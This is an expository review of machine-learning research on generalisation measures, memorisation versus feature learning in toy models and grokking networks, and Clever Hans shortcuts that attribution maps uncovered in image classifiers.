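| 5 (provisional) | CINIC-10, no batch normalisation | 15.92 | 34.57 |
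| 6 (hidden) | Flowers | 43.99 | 11.46 |
| 7 (hidden) | Pets | 12.59 | 21.98 |
| 8 (hidden) | Clothing | 9.24 | 1.48 |
| 9 (hidden) | CIFAR-10, altered copies added | 25.86 | 20.78 |

The winning measure averaged 22.9 on the hidden tasks, compared with 13.9 for margins on blends. About nine-tenths of that lead came from the flowers, and margins on blends did better on five of the eight tasks. The result is decent evidence that hidden layers contain information about overfitting, but it only weakly supports clustering and blending as the best way to read it. The winner's score on CIFAR-10 was zero for one family of networks and 25.86 for another, so success on one dataset may not carry over to a different architecture.

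The results also depended heavily on the choice of layer. On the public CIFAR-10 task, clustering alone scored 1.76 in the first layer and 25.22 in the third from last. Natekar and Sharma used the first layer when they knew nothing about the architecture. Finding the better layer requires some networks whose generalisation gaps are already known, and measuring those gaps requires test data.

### Measures that fail when training settings change

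The competition's scoring grew out of *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), which compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected that the earlier paper's averages could hide complete failures. Dziugaite and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed in one setting, such as depth or the number of training images, and checked whether each of 24 measures predicted which network had the larger generalization gap. They repeated each comparison with different random starts, making 1.6 million comparisons in all.

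Every measure was wrong every time for at least one pair of settings. Most worked well when the amount of training data changed, but some that depend on the size of the weights rose with more data even as the generalisation gap shrank. When depth changed, many measures failed in most cases. The measures were hard to judge on width because it barely affected the gap, and only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise.

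Requiring a measure never to fail is a severe test, and some of the 24 were reliable in most settings. That may be enough for choosing between two networks, but anyone trying to explain why networks generalise cannot ignore a setting in which the measure always predicts the opposite of what happens. The winning measures were not among the 24, though their score of zero on CIFAR-10 suggests a similar weakness.

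Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found larger swings in the path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on pictures of clothing. With one common optimiser (the rule that updates the weights), the path norm started at around 100,000 for small training sets. Switching to the Adam optimiser lowered it to around 0.1, and reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised it above 100,000 again, but the test error hardly changed in either case.

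Zhang and Louis accept the objection that a good measure should respond to the optimiser, since the optimiser affects what a network learns. But they argue that the measure should change when the predictions change, and only then. Measures of the size of a single layer's weights don't meet this requirement. In a two-layer network with ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, multiplying the first layer's weights by ten and dividing the second layer's by ten changes any such measure but leaves the function the network computes exactly the same.

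### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

Some failures are unavoidable. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) asked whether a method that uses only a network's training set and the function it has learned could accurately estimate the network's true error for every training algorithm and every source of data.

Suppose a network can fit any assignment of two labels to 1,000 images, and it is trained on 500 of them. One training algorithm happens to favour the true labelling and gets all 1,000 right. Another picks at random among the labellings that fit the training images, so it gets about half of the other 500 wrong, an overall error of 25%. If the unseen labels could be anything, nothing in the training set or the learned function shows which case applies. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 12.5%, which is off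 by 12.5 points in both cases.

The theorem generalises this example. The VC dimension *d* is the largest number of inputs that a class of networks can label in every possible way. When the number of training examples *n* is at most *d*/2, no estimate can be reliably closer to the truth than about

(*d* − *n*) / 4*d*

which is 1/8 when *n* is half of *d*. This isn't confined to a few contrived cases, since any method fails on roughly half the combinations of algorithm and labelling that the theorem considers.

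The proof allows the labels to be unrelated to the images and assumes that the method is not given the training algorithm. Providing the algorithm helps only partly, because a second theorem shows that if an algorithm learns certain kinds of data well, no method can estimate its error reliably across all kinds of data.

Gastpar and colleagues conclude that a bound should state which data or algorithms it is meant for, and they acknowledge disagreement about which published bounds their theorems cover. The theorems don't rule out tight bounds for specified data or algorithms, or measuring error on held-out data. They also don't rule out success in the competition, where the images had sensible labels and entrants only had to rank the networks. A measure that succeeds there must rely on some property of natural images or of the way people usually train networks.

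### Reading the weights alone

The winning measures are hard to apply to large language models, whose developers often keep the training data secret. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed an alternative that needs only the weights, and *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020) applied it to published models. For a layer with weight matrix *W*, it examines the eigenvalues of *WᵀW*, which are the squares of the factors by which the layer stretches its input in different directions. In a large random matrix the eigenvalues stay within a limited range, whereas training tends to produce a tail of much larger ones. The method fits a power law to this tail:

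density of eigenvalues near *λ* ∝ *λ*^(−α)

Doubling *λ* divides the density by 4 when α is 2 and by 64 when α is 6, so a small α means a heavy tail. According to the theory, well-trained layers have an α between 2 and 6, a lower value indicates overfitting, and a higher one indicates too little training. *SETOL* (2025) adds that these spectral measures track a model's accuracy, whereas traditional measures tend to describe only the generalisation gap.

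Two papers from late 2026 reach opposite verdicts. Mahoney is a co-author of the favourable one, *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026). It derives a related score from the last layer's eigenvalues:

score = ½ log(arithmetic mean / geometric mean) + constant

A lower score should mean a better model. The rank correlation between score and accuracy was −0.71 for a large group of ImageNet classifiers, −0.66 for six Pythia language models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. The language-model results are weak evidence, because with only six models, a correlation of at least 0.77 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten. Larger models are usually better, so ranking them by size might work just as well. The score did not correlate with accuracy for vision transformers or for networks with dropout before the last layer.

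Wilson and colleagues report much higher correlations, 0.986 and 0.965, between a version of the score and the test loss of two Pythia models during training. But they set one constant in that version using the point in training where test error was lowest, so the calculation used test data.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, tested α by resetting one layer of a trained network at a time. They began with 100 small networks that classified handwritten digits with 96.8% accuracy and had an average α between 2 and 6 in every layer. Resetting a middle layer to its initial values reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points but often pushed α far outside that range. Filling a layer with fresh random values reduced accuracy to about chance, yet some of those layers still had an α of around 5. In two ImageNet classifiers and two sizes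 of GPT-2, α was also almost unrelated to performance after random resets, with rank correlations between −0.134 and 0.006.

In a further experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues held α fixed throughout training and found that networks with α between 2 and 6 did no better than those with α between 18 and 20. They suggest that most trained networks fall in the "good" range partly because of how people usually initialise and train them.

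These experiments show that a good α is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. They don't rule out a useful correlation among ordinary models, because resetting a layer produces a network that nobody would normally build. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) suggests where such a correlation holds. Its spectral measures predicted the amount of label noise almost perfectly when only the noise varied, but failed when the training settings varied.

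## Two small networks whose memorisation can be read in full

In January 2023 two groups published explanations of how a network stores a memorised example and what replaces it when the network starts to generalise, which measures such as clustering and α do not show. They studied networks small enough to trace almost completely, one that copies lists of numbers and one that adds.

### Storing examples as a polygon

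Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained a toy model at the AI company Anthropic to copy its input through a bottleneck. Each input *x* is a list of 10,000 numbers that stand for features. Each number is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise random between 0 and 1, so a typical input has about ten active features. The researchers rescaled every input to length 1. The model is

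*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*)

The matrix *W* compresses the input *x* to a hidden vector *h*, which has two numbers in the main experiments. The transpose of *W* expands *h* back to the size of the input. The model then adds a bias *b* and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to produce the output *x*′. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x*′.

At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so a model with two hidden dimensions must use superposition to represent more than two features. Because the features' directions then overlap, activating one feature also partly activates its neighbours. If features are rarely active together, a negative bias can push this interference below zero, where ReLU removes it. The definition of superposition in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) requires that a single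 decoder can recover each feature to a given accuracy.

Earlier toy models, trained on unlimited data, had arranged sparse features as a pentagon. Henighan and colleagues trained theirs on a fixed set of *T* examples. When *T* was small, the feature directions were messily scattered, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with *T* corners. The model had stored the examples in superposition, as if each were a feature.

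The arithmetic is easy to follow for five examples that have no active features in common. Suppose *W* sends them to the corners of a regular pentagon whose corners are a distance *r* from the centre, with *r*² = 1.45. Expanding the first example's hidden vector brings back all five examples at once, each multiplied by *r*² times the cosine of the angle between its corner and the first:

| Stored example | Angle | After expansion | After a bias of −0.45 | After ReLU |
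|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first itself | 0° | 1.45 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Its two neighbours | 72° | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| The two far corners | 144° | −1.17 | −1.62 | 0 |

Only the first example remains, at its original size. With more examples, the corners lie closer together, so the polygon has to be larger to keep them apart. For 100 examples, *r*² is about 500. With unlimited numerical precision, the model could store any number of non-overlapping examples in two dimensions.

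An unseen input has a different mixture of active features, so the model generally does not map it to the right corner and returns a mix of stored examples. When *T* was large, the model instead assigned five features to the corners of a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. It still copied most inputs badly, but what it had learned also applied to new ones. The average test loss had a clear bump between these two regimes, so this small model shows double descent even though its data contain no wrong labels.

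### Measuring an example's share of the space

To follow the change, Henighan and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a training example, which measures how much of the hidden space it has to itself:

*Dᵢ* = ‖*hᵢ*‖² / Σ*ⱼ* (*ĥᵢ* · *hⱼ*)²

Here *hᵢ* is the example's hidden vector and *ĥᵢ* is the same vector scaled to length 1. The sum runs over all training examples, including *i*. An example whose hidden vector is at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. Two examples with identical hidden vectors, at right angles to the rest, have a dimensionality of 1/2 each.

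For the pentagon, all the hidden vectors have the same length, so *r*² cancels and only the squared cosines remain. They are 1 for the example itself, 0.095 for each neighbour and 0.655 for each far corner:

*D* = 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 1 / 2.5 = 2/5

Five examples therefore divide two dimensions equally. In general, *T* examples in a regular polygon each get 2/*T* of a dimension, and models trained on small datasets followed this closely. The same formula applies to features, using the columns of *W*. With large datasets, the five pentagon features each had somewhat less than 2/5 of a dimension, which Henighan and colleagues attribute to small contributions from the thousands of other features.

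### Why the model changes when it does

An earlier section described the suggestion that a language model starts to generalise when it can no longer store examples separately. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose replication appears with the paper by Henighan and colleagues, tested a version of this idea in the toy model by varying weight decay, which limits the size of *W* and therefore of the polygon. If the model changes because it can no longer store examples separately, stronger weight decay should make it change at a smaller dataset size. Jermyn found that weight decay had no effect on the dataset size at which the model changed.

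The amount of data needed to learn features did depend on how often they occurred. Models trained on data of very different sparsity all began to learn features once the dataset contained each one roughly ten times. For a feature active once in 1,000 examples, that takes about 10,000 examples. The pattern was less clear in models with more hidden dimensions.

In *More findings on maximal data dimension*, Marius Hobbhahn reports that double descent occurred ten times earlier when he made the features ten times as frequent. He also found double descent with other loss functions and with an extra ReLU between the layers.

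The number of examples at which the change happens is less consistent. Jermyn saw the model switch to features at about 20,000 examples, whereas in the original experiment it switched at about 5,000. His test loss in the middle regime reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Neither he nor the original researchers could find the difference in set-up that caused this.

This may be partly because training often failed to find the best solution. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan tried a range of learning rates and found that memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. The models that learned features from 10,000 examples had therefore missed a memorising solution with lower training loss. Poor optimisation also produced the messy arrangements in the middle regime, and the researchers expect it to be less common in models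 with more hidden dimensions.

The way the model memorised changed at around 1,000 examples. Above that size, some examples share active features, so the model could not store each one exactly and stored clusters of similar examples instead. This partly supports the idea that a model shares information once it cannot keep examples apart. But the change to clusters was gradual, and the model was still memorising. The dataset size at which it switched to general features depended on how the researchers trained it.

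### How often an example must repeat

Jermyn also repeated examples in datasets large enough for the model to learn features. Two or three copies of an example changed nothing. In one dataset of 30,000 examples, an example that appeared five times displaced a feature from one corner of the pentagon and took its place. When Jermyn repeated more than five different examples often enough, the model stored five of them and learned none of the features.

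A rough calculation gives the threshold. Suppose there are *N* features, each active with probability *p*. A feature is active in about *pT* examples, so learning it reduces the total loss by an amount proportional to *pT*. One example has about *pN* active features. If it appears *R* times, storing it reduces the loss by an amount proportional to *R* × *pN*. Storing the example is the better use of a corner when

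*R* > *T* / *N*

up to a constant factor. In Jermyn's experiments the dividing line was close to *R* = 0.4 *T*/*N* for the larger datasets, while small datasets needed more copies than *T*/*N*. Doubling the dataset then doubles the number of copies needed, so what counts is the share of the data that the copies make up. Repetition also makes language models more likely to store a passage, but the constant 0.4 comes from a model with two hidden dimensions and there is no reason to expect it elsewhere.

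### Looking for stored digits

Researchers usually do not know which features a real network has learned, but they do know its training examples, so they can compute the dimensionality of each. Chris Olah, a co-author of the toy-model paper, tried this on a network with 512 hidden units that classifies the handwritten digits of MNIST. A real example activates several features at once, so he searched for the direction *v* in which the example stands out most from the rest:

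*D*\**ᵢ* = max over *v* of (*v* · *hᵢ*)² / Σ*ⱼ* (*v* · *hⱼ*)²

Most digits had similar values, but a few had values almost 100 times higher, and those tended to look strange. Olah was tempted to conclude that the network had memorised these few, though he called the evidence far from conclusive.

Hobbhahn's follow-up, *More findings on maximal data dimension*, makes that conclusion doubtful. He reproduced the curve, but it looked almost the same in an untrained network with random weights, and the two networks ranked the digits in much the same order. He had expected the digits that the trained network misclassified to have low values, but they were spread across the whole range. A strangely drawn digit produces an unusual hidden vector even in an untrained network, so a high value may show only that the image is unusual. Hobbhahn still became more convinced that the measure captures something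 meaningful. He also warned that the search for *v* gives plausible-looking but wrong results if it stops too early.

### A network that adds by rotation

Whether the toy model stores examples or learns features depends on the size of its dataset. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that switches from storing examples to learning features during a single training run.

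One of the two networks is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models. It learns addition modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Storing the training answers takes about 26,000 bits, well within the capacity of a network this size. The network soon reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs while its test accuracy stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the data (epochs), test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

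By the end of training, the network had placed the numbers around circles, much like the hours on a clock. It represents the number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that sets how far around the circle each step goes. To add *a* and *b*, it combines the two angles:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

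The output layer then gives each candidate answer *c* the score

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*

This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer. But on a single circle with *k* = 1, an answer that is one too high scores 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the answer that is one too high gets about −2.

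Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's computation. Removing any of the five key frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Four more networks trained from different random starts used the same method with other frequencies.

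### Progress while test accuracy is flat

Knowing the final algorithm allowed the researchers to go back and look for it earlier in training, with two measures:

- *Restricted loss* keeps only the key frequencies in the output. It falls when the general algorithm starts to work, even if other parts of the network are still getting in its way.
- *Excluded loss* removes the key frequencies and measures the loss on the training pairs. A network that has memorised the pairs barely needs those frequencies, so its excluded loss stays low. It rises as the network comes to depend on the general algorithm.

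| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

For 8,000 epochs the ordinary training and test curves barely change, but the excluded loss shows that the network is gradually switching from stored answers to addition by rotation on the training pairs. Test accuracy remains low because the memorised part still adds noise to the output. It jumps only during cleanup, when the network removes that part, and by then the general algorithm is already in place.

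Weight decay appears to cause both changes. Once the training loss is near zero, weight decay favours solutions that reach that loss with smaller weights, and addition by rotation needs smaller weights than memorising 3,830 answers. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the network never generalised and its excluded loss never rose.

Whether and when a network generalised also depended on the amount of training data. Networks trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs had not generalised after 40,000 epochs, those trained on 30% to 50% grokked, and those trained on 60% or more generalised at once. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this is because a list of answers gets longer with every pair, whereas the rotation algorithm stays the same size.

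Later work supports this account of two competing solutions. Barez and colleagues report that it correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on a smaller dataset. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes weight decay pruning the frequencies that the final algorithm does not use. The account explains why a network keeps one solution, but not why training finds it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that earlier work had not fully explained why training on addition data produces periodic features.

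The two measures are of limited use as a warning system because the key frequencies come from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that avoids this by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest, but it still requires knowing that the solution will be periodic. Neither measure can be used to predict when test accuracy will jump.

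### A rule hidden by memorised mistakes

With clean data, the network eventually drops what it memorised. It cannot do so if some of the training answers are wrong, because the general rule does not produce the wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports on two-layer networks trained on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% of the training answers replaced by wrong ones. The networks fitted the wrong answers and did badly on the test pairs.

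A network can learn the rule and still score poorly on the test. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%, even for networks trained on 80% wrong answers. The discarded frequencies retained most of the ability to reproduce the wrong answers but contributed little to test accuracy.

Liu and Lu also tried to separate the rule from the exceptions by selecting whole neurons. They ranked neurons by how much they could affect the output and kept the ones that gave the best accuracy on held-out data. Accuracy improved, but far less than when they filtered frequencies across the whole network. The rule and the exceptions shared neurons, and separating them required knowing what form the rule would take. Without that knowledge, a search for "memorisation neurons" would have missed most of the possible separation.

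Early in training, these networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones, as did a small classifier of handwritten digits. This complicates Arpit and colleagues' finding that networks learn patterns first and exceptions later. Liu and Lu updated the weights using the whole dataset at each step, which may partly explain the difference.

### One algorithm or several

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that a small change in the transformer's design produces a different algorithm for addition. They called the rotation algorithm the Clock. In a network that gives both inputs fixed and equal attention, they found another algorithm, the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

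On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum. The method fails for opposite numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The score for each answer therefore has an extra factor that shrinks to zero for opposite numbers:

Pizza score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

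After the researchers isolated one circle in the network with fixed attention, this formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. The network made up for the failures by using several circles. It got 32.8% of the pairs right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

Two later papers by an overlapping group dispute that these are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one method, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the sets overlap at the correct answer. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, analysed a Clock network and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, the inputs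 to a group of neurons with the same frequency formed the flat disc expected from averaging, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the Clock, as originally described, does not arise naturally in practice.

All sides agree that the networks place numbers on circles and use a limited set of frequencies. The restricted and excluded losses rely on these points, so the dispute doesn't undermine them. How the networks combine their two inputs is less certain. Nanda and colleagues said they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm, and their interventions are strong evidence about which frequencies the output needs, but other researchers still arrived at a different description of this intermediate step. Much larger networks will leave more room for such disagreements.

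### How far the results carry

Neither original paper claims to explain memorisation in large models. Henighan and colleagues call their idea a "naive mechanistic theory" and leave open whether it applies to real models. Nanda and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept that took a lot of manual work and produced measures for one task.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that real language models also use superposition, representing many more features than they have dimensions, and that their behaviour agrees quantitatively with a related toy model. This result is about features, though, and does not show that language models store training passages as corners of a polygon.

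Superposition also makes large models harder to read. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) illustrates the problem with the same two-equation model. Multiplying *Wᵀ* by *W* gives the effective connection between every pair of features, and many of these connections exist only because the features' directions overlap, like the 0.45 between neighbouring corners of the pentagon. In a language model, these accidental connections can be as strong as the useful ones, so ignoring weak connections does not separate the two kinds. Olah and colleagues think this may be the main obstacle to reading a whole large model, though they describe their note as very preliminary.

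*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found grokking in an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures, and the generator again used periodic features. The task is still modular addition, so this mainly extends the earlier result to another kind of network.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) is the most direct attempt to trace how generalisation follows memorisation in a large language model. Li and colleagues examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, or "experts". They counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed low. Different groups of texts reached that point at different times, and performance on related benchmark questions improved later. Over the same period, different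 texts' routes through the experts became more alike. Li and colleagues report that two measures of these routes correlate strongly with benchmark scores, and propose using them to monitor generalisation with little computation and no test set.

This is weak evidence of grokking in the sense that Nanda and colleagues studied. OLMoE saw most of its training text only once, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a text can be low before the model has trained on it. Such a loss reflects general knowledge of language rather than memorisation of that text. Li and colleagues also grouped benchmark questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, which makes a jump in accuracy at that point almost inevitable. The changes in routing may still be useful for monitoring, but they are correlations. Researchers could test the algorithm proposed for the adding network by removing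 it and seeing the answers fail, but nobody has identified an equivalent algorithm in OLMoE.

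## The horse classifier that read a source tag

Researchers can sometimes find a shortcut by learning which part of an image produced the network's answer, without having to trace its whole algorithm, as was done for the small networks that add. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two photograph classifiers this way in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. One recognised many horses by a source tag, a line of text that a picture website had printed in the corner.

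Both classifiers were tested on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network first trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset. The other, which relied on the tag, was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the edges and textures in each area of a picture as a long list of numbers and gives each number a weight. The two had nearly the same average precision for horses, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one. The Fisher classifier scored 80.45 out of 100 and the network 81.60.

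### From the score back to the pixels

Lapuschkin and colleagues made their attribution maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the output score and divides it among the neurons one layer down, in proportion to how much each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share in the same way, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. If neuron *i* has the activation *aᵢ* and feeds neuron *j* through the weight *wᵢⱼ*, its contribution is *zᵢⱼ* = *aᵢwᵢⱼ*, and its share of the score, called its relevance, is

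*Rᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* (*zᵢⱼ* / Σ*ₖ* *zₖⱼ*) *Rⱼ*

Suppose a tiny network has one input for the tag, with the value 2, and one for the horse, with the value 1. They feed two hidden neurons:

*A* = 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8

*B* = 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2

The horse score is *A* + 2*B* = 12, with *A* having a relevance of 8 and *B* a relevance of 4. The tag supplied six-eighths of *A* and half of *B*, so its relevance is 6 + 2 = 8. The horse gets the remaining 2 + 2 = 4, and the two relevances add up to the score of 12.

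A sensitivity map, the common kind described in the first section, would mark the tag and the horse equally, even though the tag contributed twice as much to this score. This is because a small increase in either input raises the score by four times that amount.

The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 5 and −4.9 add up to 0.1, so one input would get 50 times the neuron's relevance and the other −49 times. Several variants of the rule avoid this, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used different ones for the two classifiers. A difference between the classifiers' maps could therefore come partly from the choice of rule, so it is worth checking the difference by experiment.

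### Removing the tag and adding it

For one picture of a horse and rider, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where the tag was. The researchers then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset, which came from a single horse-themed website.

When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow. The Fisher classifier had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it labelled the edited one "horse".

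A broader comparison supports the evidence from those individual pictures. The Fisher classifier recognised a considerably larger share of horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones. The network's performance differed little between the two groups, which suggests that the tagged pictures weren't simply easier.

The benchmark could not reveal the fault because the tag was on about a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training set and the test set, so the classifier could get test answers right by recognising the tag. Comparing the two classifiers' scores would have drawn attention to birds, dogs and sheep instead, where the Fisher classifier did much worse than the network. Researchers used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tag, although it was plainly visible in the pictures.

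The Fisher classifier had other shortcuts. It recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the network did better on horses and boats. The Fisher classifier computes separate numbers for each area of the picture, which makes it easy to give weight to a texture in one corner. The network had also learned from ImageNet what many animals and vehicles look like before it saw the smaller dataset.

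### Sorting the maps into groups

Looking at maps one by one is slow, and most will not show a shortcut that affects only some pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person needs to look at only a few from each group. It shrinks every map to a small grid, 20 by 20 in their main analysis, links each map to the ones most similar to it, and estimates how many separate groups the links form.

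The estimate comes from a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Its simplest form is *L* = *D* − *W*, where *W* records the strength of the link between each pair of maps and *D* is a diagonal matrix of each map's total link strength. The number of zero eigenvalues of *L* equals the number of groups with no links between them.

Suppose two maps highlight the corner and two highlight the centre, with a link of strength 1 inside each pair. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins a corner map to a centre map, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump from 0.10 to 2 still indicates two groups.

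The eigenvalues indicated four groups among the Fisher classifier's horse maps. The classifier recognised the pictures in one group by the horse and rider, and those in another by the hurdles at riding competitions. It recognised the pictures in the other two groups, one upright and one wide, by the tag. Clustering the photographs themselves produced only one group, because the tag covers very few pixels. Horses also had the most clearly separated groups of all 20 classes, so someone who did not suspect the tag would have known which class to inspect first.

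The researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting maps by hand, so its reappearance served as a test of SpRAy. SpRAy also found something new in the neural network's aeroplane maps, an unusual group in which the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had filled the space above and below wide pictures by repeating the border pixels. For a plane in flight, this produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane.

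Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this by changing the padding. Replacing the strips with random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, while sky-blue strips raised it for pictures without aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected the maps for all 20 classes by hand. It was less serious than the source tag because the network did not rely mainly on the strips to recognise aeroplanes.

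With SpRAy, a person still has to recognise that a group of maps shows a shortcut. The next section describes controlled tests of how well attribution maps support that judgement.

### Models trained without labels

Developers now build many image classifiers by training a small classifier on the representations of a general-purpose model, which learned to represent images without labels for any particular task. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in these general-purpose models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), and published a journal version in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

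A model of this kind has no "horse" score to trace back. Kauffmann and colleagues instead explained why it represents two pictures as similar. They measured similarity by multiplying the two representations number by number and adding up the products, then divided each product among pairs of regions. Suppose one number in the representation is 3 for the first chest X-ray, of which printed text contributes 2 and the lungs 1. For the second X-ray it is 4, of which text contributes 3 and the lungs 1. The product is

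(2 + 1) × (3 + 1) = 6 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 12

Half of the similarity comes from text in both pictures and only a twelfth from the lungs in both.

Their first real example was PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images. They used its representations to train a COVID-19 classifier on scans from two collections, only one of which contained COVID-19 cases. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, with both diagnoses weighted equally. It correctly classified every test scan from the collection without COVID-19, but in the other collection it wrongly reported the disease in 40% of the scans without it (only about ten of 25, so the exact rate is uncertain). The explanations showed that PubMedCLIP represented COVID-19 scans as similar largely because they had similar text printed on them.

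The general-purpose model CLIP had a fault much like the horse classifier's. It represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the lower left corner. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP's representations to distinguish eight kinds of truck, then added a logo to every test picture. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, even though the added logo carried no information about the kind of truck. Classifiers built on two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, lost at most 0.3 percentage points.

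SimCLR and Barlow Twins had a different weakness. In photographs of people with fish, their representations depended on the people and hardly at all on the fish. On a test set with a person in every picture, accuracy at distinguishing 16 kinds of fish fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. That test set also had a different balance of species, and an ordinary classifier trained with labels lost two percentage points on it, so this weakness explains only part of the drop.

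Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these faults more to the training methods than to the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, which printed text and faces often make easier. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle appears in most of the crops.

BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, warns that such a fault can spread to every specialised model built on the same base. The harm depends on the data used to train each specialised model. Training would push a truck classifier to use CLIP's information about logos only if logos help to predict the kind of truck in its training pictures.

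Correcting the base model can protect many classifiers at once. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, accuracy on the trucks with added logos rose to 85.0%, almost the same as without logos.

They also found a fault like the aeroplane padding in a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compares each new picture with pictures of flawless products. The detector relied partly on fine pixel noise. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths this noise away, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Slightly blurring all the pictures beforehand restored most of its performance.

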